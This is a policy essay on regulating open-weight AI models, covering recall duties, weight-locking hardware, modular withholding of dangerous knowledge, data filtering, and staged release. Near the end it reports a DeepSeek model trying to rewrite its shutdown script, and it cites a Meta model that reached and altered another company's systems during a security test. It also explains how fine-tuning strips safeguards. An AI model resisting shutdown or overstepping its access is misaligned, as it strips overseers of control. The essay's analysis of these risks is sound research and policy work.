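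CEPS wants the EU to give model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face specific duties, and to give the AI Office enough expertise to test models for dangerous cyber capabilities itself. The Digital Services Act already imposes duties on Hugging Face, which CEPS understates when it describes the site as having no regulatory mandate. But the Act doesn't require the site to assess a model's capabilities or trace its derivatives.

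European regulators have much more influence over a large site that does business in the EU than over an anonymous file-sharing network. Regulators could require that site to delete a model and block identical uploads, and could make hosts with European customers stop running it. A foreign site with no European business could ignore them. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute considers halting downloads worthwhile because it slows a model's spread. The Institute also suggests that developers offer a safer replacement to make the old version obsolete sooner.

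### The open-source software steward

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, offers a model for lighter continuing duties on people who publish code. It sets security requirements for products with digital components. Manufacturers have the heaviest duties, but the Act has a separate category for an "open-source software steward", an organisation other than the manufacturer that provides sustained support for particular open-source products intended for commercial use and helps keep them viable. Some software foundations are stewards in this sense.

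Under Article 24, a steward must have a documented security policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling and voluntary reporting of vulnerabilities. It must cooperate with authorities that ask for help in reducing a security risk. If it is involved in developing the product, it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. It must report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development, and inform affected users.

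A steward does not have to find every copy of the software or make users install a correction. Authorities can require a steward to correct a breach of its own duties, but the Act exempts stewards from administrative fines.

Few of these duties apply yet. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, starting with an early warning within 24 hours. The Act gives this early start only to the article on manufacturers' reports. Article 24, which extends reporting duties to stewards, takes effect on 11 December 2027. On the stronger reading, stewards therefore have no binding duties under the Act in December 2026, though one could argue that their reporting duty began with the manufacturers'.

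A similar category for published models could require developers to provide a security contact, keep a public record of known flaws, warn users and cooperate with investigators. Developers can do all of this without controlling anyone's copy. Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, already works this way. When someone privately reports a flaw, Drupal's security team keeps it confidential while developers prepare a fix, then publishes a warning and tells site owners to upgrade.

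The comparison with software has limits. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with product weaknesses that attackers can exploit, but a model may be dangerous because it helps people attack other products, and updating the model won't stop that. The steward category also wouldn't suit companies such as Moonshot, which sells access to Kimi K3 and restricts some commercial use. If the law treated every company that publishes weights as a steward, a large business could get lighter duties intended for organisations that support other people's work.

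### Responsibility should follow control

Drupal's founder, Dries Buytaert, proposes in *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his website, a general rule that each participant should answer for the decisions it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and the decision to release, storage sites for showing where files came from and checking that they are intact, and product builders for what the system may do. Users would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

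He compares this with road safety. Manufacturers certify that cars meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later causes harm. For open-weight models, the principle would let a regulator require a host to stop running a dangerous model, without asking the developer to switch off a copy that someone else runs. A company that connects a model to a hospital's systems would also be responsible for limiting what the model can do there.

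One objection is that developers could escape responsibility by giving up control. A company that hosts its model must deal with misuse for years, while one that publishes the weights can say that others are now responsible for misuse. Buytaert partly answers this by holding developers responsible for the release itself, and he accepts that publication may be the last point at which anyone has meaningful control. His answer works only if that responsibility covers uses of the weights that the developer could reasonably have expected.

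Dividing responsibility can also leave gaps. Suppose a developer tests a model properly, someone else removes its safeguards, a storage site accepts the modified model, and a host runs it for a criminal. Each company may argue that another was better able to prevent the harm. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications after release as unsettled.

A company's control also depends partly on what it chooses to know. A host that keeps no records can truthfully say it didn't notice a customer's crimes, and a storage site that never checks where its models came from can say the same about a banned derivative. If legal duties depended only on the control a company already had, both companies would benefit from staying ignorant. Duties could instead depend on what each company could reasonably have done. For example, a storage site could compare checksums with little effort,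 while a host that reviewed every private conversation would do far more damage to its customers' privacy.

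## Designs for weights that can be switched off or locked

Regulators could ask more of developers if developers could keep some control over copies of a model after publishing it. Engineers have proposed ways to lock a model's weights so that they run only with the developer's permission. Developers can also leave dangerous abilities out of the published version, which gives them less reason to withdraw it later.

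### Encrypted weights in protected hardware

An ordinary computer holds a model's weights in readable form while it runs the model, so whoever controls the computer can copy them. Some newer processors and AI chips offer a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to keep out even the computer's owner. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that these chips use built-in keys to encrypt data leaving the processor. The chips also isolate the model from other software on the same machine.

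A developer could use such chips to control a model it has handed over:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives customers the encrypted file.
2. A customer's machine starts the approved software in protected mode, and the chip signs a record of what it has loaded. This step is called attestation.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature, which the chip's manufacturer vouches for, and sends a key that only the protected software can read.
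4. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model.

The developer withdraws the model by no longer sending the key. A machine that has already loaded the weights can keep running the model until it restarts, unless the software also has to check in regularly.

Google already uses protected hardware to put its Gemini models on customers' premises. In April 2026 the cloud company Cirrascale announced that it would supply Gemini on servers that can run without an internet connection. According to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the model exists only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protection, the server shuts down and must be returned to Cirrascale, Google or its manufacturer, Dell. To get a new version, the customer either connects briefly to Google over a private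 line or swaps the server.

The protection slows models only slightly when the software is well configured. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models with up to 397 billion weights on one server, with the protection on and then off. With it on, a model with 229 billion weights produced about 1.5% less output when running on four chips and about 3% less on eight. Poorly configured software reduced output by 30–40%, mostly because of avoidable delays in communication between the processor and the AI chips. On the previous generation of Nvidia chips, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured losses of 4–8%.

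Tse and colleagues nevertheless say that nobody has yet demonstrated cryptographic and hardware locks for open-weight models at the scale of the most capable ones. The speed tests show that large models can run in protected hardware, but a public release would also need a key system for thousands of strangers' machines. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying licensed weights to a single device in this way and describes the idea as new. Casper and colleagues expect the need for specialised, secure hardware to exclude many users, and think such locks could at best improve safety in niche applications.

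Security is the larger uncertainty. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the protection worked. The developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the approved software and its own key server. It also has to trust that the chip can resist an owner who can open the case and work on it for months. Researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from several generations of protected hardware.

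Extracting the weights from a single server is enough to defeat the lock. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a locked server, and each server has a one in 10,000 chance of having its weights extracted. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one extraction is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Whoever extracts the weights can upload an unlocked copy, and refusing keys then affects only the customers who still use the locked version.

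### Weights that need regular authorisation

Software alone can also lock weights, though less securely. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that encrypts the weights and can fetch the key automatically from an online service, which first checks whether the user still has permission. Users need only ordinary Python software. But the decrypted weights are in ordinary memory, where a determined user can copy them, so the format suits a company that shares a private model with partners it mostly trusts.

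Other designs build the lock into the model. *AuthNet* (2024) trains a model to work properly only when its input contains a secret pattern. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) treats a small set of especially influential weights as the key and keeps them inside protected hardware. The developer then updates only those weights, so the rest of the model stays locked after each update. Someone who obtains the secret pattern or the protected weights can pass them on.

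A more general limit follows from the definitions in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025). A release scheme uses a secret key to turn the original weights W into a released version W′, which users run with a public key. The scheme is correct if W′ gives the same results as W. But if a user can run W′ on an ordinary computer without contacting anyone, they can keep running it indefinitely. Scrambling the weights may make them harder to modify, but making them expire requires something outside the user's control, such as a server that must reply or a protected chip with a reliable clock.

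The length of each authorisation determines how quickly a recall takes effect. If authorisation lasts 30 days and users renew on different dates, their copies will stop an average of 15 days after the developer ends renewals, and the last will stop after 30. A user who renews every day will have nearly 30 days left if the internet connection fails, but can also keep running a recalled model for nearly 30 days. Authorisation that lasts only an hour would make recall much faster, but if the key server failed and stayed down, every copy would stop within an hour.

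The developer could also use these renewals to help monitor the model's spread, by counting the copies that still request permission. It wouldn't need to see anyone's prompts, but it would learn which machines were using the model and when.

Casper and colleagues discuss two designs that require the developer's help much more often. In a split deployment, the user runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. The two sides exchange data for every token, which slows the answer, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. The second design uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The developer could publish encrypted weights and remain the only one able to prepare users' inputs for them. In practice, existing systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer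 than GLM-5.3 has.

### Withholding dangerous abilities as modules

A developer can instead try to collect a dangerous ability in one removable part of the model and leave that part out of the release. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model.

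When the model trains on general text, its shared weights learn as usual. When it trains on text about viruses, the shared weights and the virology module both help predict the next word, but the module does most of the learning. In the main experiment, the shared weights learned from only half the batches of sensitive text. Letting them learn from more would make the model better at virology but leave more of that knowledge outside the module. During some of the general training, a randomly chosen module is also active, so the model learns to work with or without it.

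After training, each module E_i has a switch m_i, set to 1 or 0. A layer adds up the outputs m_i × E_i(h), where h is the layer's input, so setting a switch to 0 removes that module's contribution. Deleting the module from the published file has the same effect and also prevents users from switching it back on. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that one training run with four modules gives 16 possible versions.

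Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They compared it with filtering, which meant training a separate model for each of five combinations of subjects and leaving out the unwanted texts each time. GRAM removed the subjects about as well with a fifth as much training. It also removed them more effectively when only half of the training texts had labels, with a score of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. A score of 0.60 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training, so lower is better.

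The team then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, and much better than a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. The team describes this as a test against a limited attacker and expects that more data or computing power could restore some of the knowledge.

The largest model the GRAM researchers tested had five billion weights, and GLM-5.3 has about 150 times as many. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether anyone could use them to plan an attack, and they don't know how later training to turn a model into a chatbot would affect the separation. Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate, because the skills for repairing software overlap with the skills for attacking it. Anthropic, which worked on GRAM with the company AE Studio, has not used it in any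 of its commercial models.

Withholding a module does not let the developer switch off copies already published. The developer could run the complete model on its own servers for approved laboratories, but it would have to guard the modules closely. Those in the main experiment had about 49 million weights each, or roughly 100 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. Roland and colleagues found that turning a module back on restores the ability, so one leaked module would probably restore it in every unmodified public copy.

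| Design | What the developer has to trust | Largest scale shown | Cost in speed | If one usable copy escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights in protected hardware | The chip's maker and every customer's chip | 397 billion weights, in a speed test | 1–3% with well-configured software | Anyone can run the model without a key |
| Authorisation by software alone | Every user who receives a key | None at the frontier, according to Tse and colleagues | Mainly the time needed to decrypt the file | Anyone can run the model without a key |
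| Withheld modules | Its own sorting of the training data and storage of the modules | 5 billion weights | None in the published version | The public model can regain the ability |

### Filtering the training data

A simpler method is to remove dangerous texts before training, so that the model never learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this on knowledge related to biological threats. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. Their filter searched for suspicious terms, then used a trained classifier to review the documents that contained them. Casper and colleagues note that filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but also removed many harmless documents.

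The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added later. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

*Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of the work, explains the difference. Most ordinary safeguards suppress knowledge the model still has, which can work only while users have to go through the developer's service. Someone with the weights can remove that suppression, but would have to supply any knowledge the model never had.

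That may still not be very hard. Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on the filtering study, warn that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be the greater obstacle, but nobody knows how much it would slow an attacker down. One form of filtering also failed when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss, so success may depend on how the filtering is done.

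A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the models could answer questions about biological threats when the relevant text was in the prompt. A user could connect such a model to a search engine or a collection of scientific papers.

Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of technical knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that it does less to stop a model from producing abusive language or following harmful requests. It is also hard to apply to cybersecurity, where leaving out attack methods could make the model worse at defence. Developers can filter out only the dangers they think of before training.

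### Why reported tamper resistance often does not last

Developers have also tried adding protections after a model's main training. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues trained models against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that the safeguards would survive similar attacks after release. This seemed to offer a way to protect an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

These defences have done poorly in independent tests. Casper and colleagues report that inventors often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but independent testers have overcome the best ones in several hundred training steps. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one step can use several examples. However, the UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in 2025, writing that people could undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples.

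Inventors tend to test a defence against the attacks they designed it to resist, but it may fail against other attacks, or against the same attacks with slightly different settings. A claim of tamper resistance should therefore count for little until outsiders have tried to break the defence. Defences that last longer also often reduce the model's general knowledge or fluency.

Researchers are still looking for better methods. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) tries to prepare a model before release so that it resists learning a forbidden subject later. The method succeeds if the model scores low on the forbidden subject even after an attacker fine-tunes it, and high on ordinary tasks.

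The experiments with GRAM provide more encouraging evidence for filtering. As models grew from 50 million to five billion weights, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the excluded subject and better resisted attempts to restore the knowledge. But the attacker's training data stayed the same size while the models' own training data grew, so an attacker who collected more data for a larger model might do better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that the modular approach may be a promising way to make open-weight models safer, and that testing should decide whether such methods work.

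### Would a hospital still have an open model?

A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records might choose open weights so that the records stay in the building and the model works offline. It might also want to keep using a version its doctors have tested, even if the publisher stops supporting it. If the weights can be switched off or locked, the design of that mechanism determines which of these benefits the hospital keeps.

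| What the hospital wants | Ordinary open weights | Locked server, disconnected | Locked weights with 30-day authorisation | Open weights without the dangerous modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records stay in the building | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model works during an internet outage | Yes | Yes | For up to 30 days | Yes |
| The model works if the publisher closes | Yes | Until the server must load it again | For up to 30 days | Yes |
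| The hospital can inspect and change the weights | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A locked server can meet the hospital's need for privacy. NVIDIA names healthcare among the fields where strict data rules had kept some customers from using Gemini in the cloud. But a disconnected server can't receive an order to stop, so a publisher that allows offline use can't recall the model quickly. If the publisher requires frequent renewal instead, the hospital depends on the publisher's key server almost as much as it would on a hosted model.

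Casper and colleagues don't count releases that rely on hardware locks, split deployment or homomorphic encryption as open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently. They see these methods as possible stages before a full release. Excluding them seems right even if anyone can download the encrypted file, since the file is useless without the publisher's continuing permission. A locked model is more like a hosted model that runs in the customer's building. It may suit a customer such as a hospital, but it lacks the permanence and independence that people expect from open weights.

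Filtered models and models without certain modules can still be fully open. The hospital has full control over the model it receives, although the developer could have given it a more complete one. If the hospital needs the missing virology knowledge to diagnose a rare infection, it can supply medical texts in the prompt or apply for access to the complete model.

### Who else could use the switch

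If a publisher can switch off a model, anyone who can give the publisher orders can have it switched off. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

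A similar order could also stop a model at a hospital in France if the hospital used locked weights from an American publisher, which would not happen with ordinary open weights. A key server can also block individual customers, so a government could make a publisher cut off a newspaper or a foreign charity without affecting anyone else.

Criminals who broke into the key server could stop thousands of organisations from using the model at once and demand a ransom. A publisher could also raise its prices after customers had come to depend on the model, or go bankrupt and leave nobody to renew their keys. The chip's manufacturer also has some power, because the publisher relies on its certificates to decide which machines to trust.

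Requiring the publisher to get approval from a second, independent organisation before refusing keys to existing users could reduce these dangers. So could giving hospitals a few weeks' notice, unless the model poses an immediate danger. Anthropic argued after the June order that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts. The same standard would suit an order to disable a hospital's copy.

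A trustee could also hold a spare key and release it to users if the publisher closed. This would give the hospital back some of the permanence of open weights. But the trustee could then unlock the model for everyone, and a thief who stole the spare key could unlock it without breaking into a protected chip.

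## Whether duties that cannot be met amount to a ban, and what rules could ask instead

A law can prohibit open release without mentioning it, by requiring something that nobody can do after publishing a model's weights. The argument that duties of retraction and monitoring have this effect rests on three premises:

1. The provider of a covered model must be able to end the model's use and observe it.
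2. Publishing the weights destroys that ability.
3. A provider that makes itself unable to perform a duty breaches the duty, and cannot use its inability as an excuse.

If all three are true, publishing a covered model is unlawful. Opponents of such laws can use this argument to show that the laws go too far, and people who fear open release can use it as a reason for developers to keep their weights private.

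### Whether providers must keep the ability

A duty to act in an emergency is different from a duty to have the means of acting. A passer-by may have to call an ambulance for an injured person, but doesn't have to carry a phone in case someone gets hurt. A hotel has to keep working fire extinguishers even if it never has a fire. The argument depends on a law that requires AI providers, like the hotel, to have the means of acting before an emergency happens.

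The April 2024 version of SB 1047 required developers to build a shutdown capability before they began training. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require a shutdown capability, but only from companies that offer a service. By contrast, the EU AI Act defines recall by what a measure aims to achieve, and it doesn't require providers of general-purpose models to keep a technical means of recall.

Other parts of EU law, including the code of practice's security rules, also imply that companies may publish very capable models. The AI Act excludes systemic-risk models from its open-source exemption, and that exclusion would be pointless if nobody could lawfully publish such a model.

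A defender of the argument can reply that a duty to attempt a recall is worth little if everyone knows the attempt will fail. The code also requires a company to find the risks acceptable before it supplies a model, and a company that can't correct a mistake later has more risk to account for. This is a good reason to be stricter about open release, but it doesn't justify a ban, because a company could still publish any model whose risks would be acceptable even if it could never be recalled.

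### Whether publication destroys it

Supporters of open models mostly accept that publishing weights means losing control of them. Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that set open models apart, two of which are that developers cannot rescind access and cannot monitor use. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open models, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

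Even so, the premise is overstated. A developer can still stop its own distribution, retest the model and collect incident reports, and hosts can switch off the copies they run. Developers of closed models don't have complete control either. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that people can remove a closed model's safety features by fine-tuning it, or get around them by distilling it into another model.

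The reply is that a developer's remaining powers are weakest against people who misuse the model on purpose, and that the developer doesn't control what hosting companies do. If a law requires the provider itself to be able to stop a model, Amazon's ability to stop some copies doesn't satisfy it. Developers therefore cannot meet duties to shut down other people's copies or monitor private use, but they can meet duties to withdraw the model and to monitor capabilities and incidents.

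### Whether self-inflicted inability is an excuse

Many philosophers accept the principle that "ought implies can", usually traced to Immanuel Kant, which means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall every copy, so on this principle it has no duty to do so.

But people could then escape a duty by making themselves unable to perform it. In 1984 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong described a man who promises to meet someone at six but goes to the cinema at five, knowing he will be unable to arrive on time. It seems wrong to say that his promise stopped binding him once he could no longer keep it.

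Courts have taken a similar view of contracts. In a 1935 case, a Canadian fishing company had hired a trawler that needed a government licence for its type of net. The company operated five boats but received only three licences, which it gave to other boats. It then argued that it didn't have to pay for a trawler it couldn't lawfully use. The Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from Canada, ruled that the company had to pay because it had chosen which boats would be unlicensed.

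People who hold that "ought" implies "can" could reply that the man did wrong at five, when he went to the cinema, and not at six, when he could no longer keep his promise. On this view, the developer did wrong by publishing the model and does nothing further wrong by failing to recall the copies. On either view, publishing was wrong if the developer already had a duty to remain able to recall the model.

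The choice between these views could affect the penalty. If publishing the model is the breach, the developer has committed one breach on one day. If the duty to shut the model down survives publication, the developer may be in breach every day that someone runs a copy. The AI Kill Switch Act sets a maximum penalty of $20 million a day for breaching an emergency order, so 30 days of breach could cost the developer $600 million.

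People often give up the ability to perform a duty without doing anything wrong. A surgeon who retires can no longer treat patients, and someone who sells a dog can no longer keep it on a lead. The law allows this, sometimes on conditions such as handing over medical records or registering the dog's new owner. A developer that publishes weights, however, gives them to everyone, and no new owner takes over all its duties. A law that allows open release should therefore say what a developer must do before giving up control.

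MacCarthy comes close to accepting the third premise. He argues that companies should have to reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. One of his examples is Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached and altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should excuse it from equally rigorous testing. Yet he calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea". These views are compatible because a company can perform this duty before publication.

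### Stolen weights and vanished publishers

If thieves copy a hosted model's weights and put them online, the developer cannot recall those copies, just as it could not if it had published the weights itself. If being unable to recall a model were enough to breach the duty, a developer whose model was stolen would have broken the law. Most people would instead ask whether the developer had protected the weights properly. The EU's code takes this approach by making security a separate duty.

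A stolen model posted online poses much the same danger to the public as one its developer has published, and only the developer's conduct differs. This is a reason for the law to regulate the decisions that lead to a loss of control, such as how well a company guards its weights and what it checks before publishing them.

Suppose a start-up publishes a model and goes bankrupt, and a serious flaw is found a year later. People are still running the model, but no company is left to warn them, retest the model or pay a fine. If the start-up had only hosted the model, its servers would probably have shut down when it closed. It would be strange to call the bankruptcy itself a breach, because anyone who publishes a model would then have to stay in business for as long as somebody uses it.

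Continuing duties are therefore least reliable for small publishers. A law could require them to do more before release, for example by filing a full test report, naming another organisation to handle reports of flaws, or setting money aside for later warnings.

The argument that publishing a model is unlawful holds only where the law requires the provider to keep control over every copy, as the April 2024 version of SB 1047 arguably did and the AI Kill Switch Act might. Elsewhere, the duties amount to a ban only on models that are too dangerous to release without a means of recall, a group that could grow as models improve.

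### Exempting open models

Legislators could avoid the conflict by exempting open-weight models. Supporters say open models let small companies, universities and public bodies use advanced AI cheaply, and rules written for hosted services would eliminate these benefits.

The US government has leaned toward this approach since 2024. In July of that year, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, finished a study President Biden had ordered on open-weight models. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence on risks and be ready to act. The NTIA expected its answer to change if the evidence did, so this was not a permanent exemption.

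The Trump administration went further in August 2026, when it showed companies a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the scheme applies only to closed models, and its text says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. During the 30-day review, the company limits its own employees' access to the model and logs who uses it. The White House did not plan to publish the scheme. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the scheme to open-weight models.

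The scheme would have been a poor way to control foreign models in any case. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the scheme relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, so a Chinese developer has little reason to take part.

MacCarthy objects that the reasons for reviewing closed models also apply to open ones. He rejects the claim that testing is pointless because users can remove the safeguards, saying this is no reason to leave them out. A stronger answer is that testers can remove the safeguards first and measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

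A general exemption also removes duties that open-weight developers can easily perform. Legislators could instead exempt them only from recalling other people's copies and monitoring private use, and keep the duties to test, warn and report.

### The industry letter and its critics

The letter that Nvidia published on 24 July 2026 had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) describes Nvidia and Microsoft as its joint leaders. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

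The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They add that closed models create "single points of failure", and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", but support rigorous evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms".

Waiting for demonstrated harm before regulating works badly for published weights, because people have already copied them by the time the evidence arrives. It is more sensible for a product that its maker can take back. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, write that CrowdStrike, a security company that signed the letter, reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. A rule adopted in response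 could affect DeepSeek's next model but not remove the one the hackers already had.

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

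Amodei also disputes the letter's claim about defenders. He worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants to settle such questions by testing each model. But a laboratory test mainly measures what a model can do, and whether defenders would gain more than attackers also depends on how fast hospitals, software companies and vaccine makers can respond.

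Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn revenue by selling access to models only they control. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, fear that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right.

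OpenAI's position is unclear. On 22 July Axios described it as joining Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Within days, OpenAI signed the industry letter. On 17 August, after Z.ai had presented GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman again warned about open-weight models with leading cyber skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI has also published weights itself. A company can consistently support open models in general and oppose publishing the most dangerous ones.

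### Forbidding publication above a danger threshold

A law could instead forbid developers to publish models that exceed a set level of danger. Supporters say that some abilities, such as helping a novice cause a pandemic, are too dangerous to give to everyone, however useful the model is otherwise. MacCarthy argues that mandatory reviews would have no force unless the government could ban the models that fail them.

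Such a rule is much easier to obey than a duty of recall, because a developer can comply by not publishing. It also makes the prohibition explicit, so legislators have to defend it. However, the limit is hard to set. The public loses useful models if it is too low, and nobody can correct the mistake if it is too high or the tests are too weak.

In the United States, a ban could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends designing any licensing system as if they were. When American courts allow officials to review speech in advance, they usually require a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. Under such a system, a regulator could offer developers the same safeguards, but it could not delay a model's release indefinitely while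 experts argued over the tests.

A dispute over encryption software in the 1990s is a partial precedent. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged US export rules that required him to get a licence to publish his software. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, treating the source code as speech, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. The comparison may not hold for model weights, because programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas and nobody can read billions of weights that way.

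### Moving the duty before release

Developers can do most for safety while they still have the only copy of a model. The fullest plan based on this idea is the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026, produced jointly by Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise. They took an existing framework for advanced AI and replaced the steps that assume the developer keeps control with steps that work without it.

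They judge a model's risk along four dimensions:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what conditions people use the model;
- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm with it;
- the enabling capability, meaning what it can do to make the harm possible;
- societal resilience, meaning how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

Publishing the weights makes the deployment environment less predictable. It also exposes the model to everyone from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with as much money and expertise as a developer. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They would measure the capability of the model as modified by a well-resourced attacker, rather than as released.

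A rough calculation shows how much stricter the limit might have to be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that people will discover a serious danger in a model after its release. The developer of a hosted model could suspend it within a week, so the expected period of exposure is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 weeks. If people could keep misusing published weights for two years, the expected period is 0.05 × 104 = 5.2 weeks. To match the hosted model, the open model's chance of a serious danger would have to be about 0.05%. The two-year figure is invented, and the developer of a hosted model might not notice misuse within a week, but the difference would be large under most reasonable assumptions.

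After the assessment, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people remove the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and collects feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further safeguards by the developer and hosting sites | Releases the model in stages, gives access only to vetted users, or offers it as a hosted service while evaluating the weights |
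| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line in a field such as biological threats | Suspends the release |

The zones would give a regulator a requirement that every developer can meet. But Tse and colleagues set no numerical boundaries between them. They ask for an overall judgement of whether the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb, so two careful developers could judge the same model differently. A developer that wants to publish will also be tempted to place its model in the green zone, so a law based on the zones would need an outside body to check the decision.

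The framework also leaves out the risk of losing control of a model, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. Concordia AI's own tests give some reason to reconsider. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who run downloaded weights don't get those safeguards and would have to add their own.

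DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December 2026. The company approves a model's hosted service and the release of its weights separately. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek may publish a model that is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. A model that equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier in any of these fields, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

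DeepSeek also tests candidates for open release without the safeguards that its hosted service adds. These are serious conditions for a company known for open release, but DeepSeek sets the margin, runs the process and can change the policy. A regulator could require the same steps by law and check the evidence.

### What a stage is for

Staged release works only if people use the time between stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Ding and Anderson, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks and alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before publishing. Those organisations could begin repairs before attackers had the model.

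Two weeks is a short time to fix security flaws before a model's weights are released. A hospital that needs 30 days to test and install a security update would still be exposed for 16 days after the weights came out, even if it heard about the flaw on the first day. Z.ai's example therefore supports staged release in general more than it supports a two-week standard.

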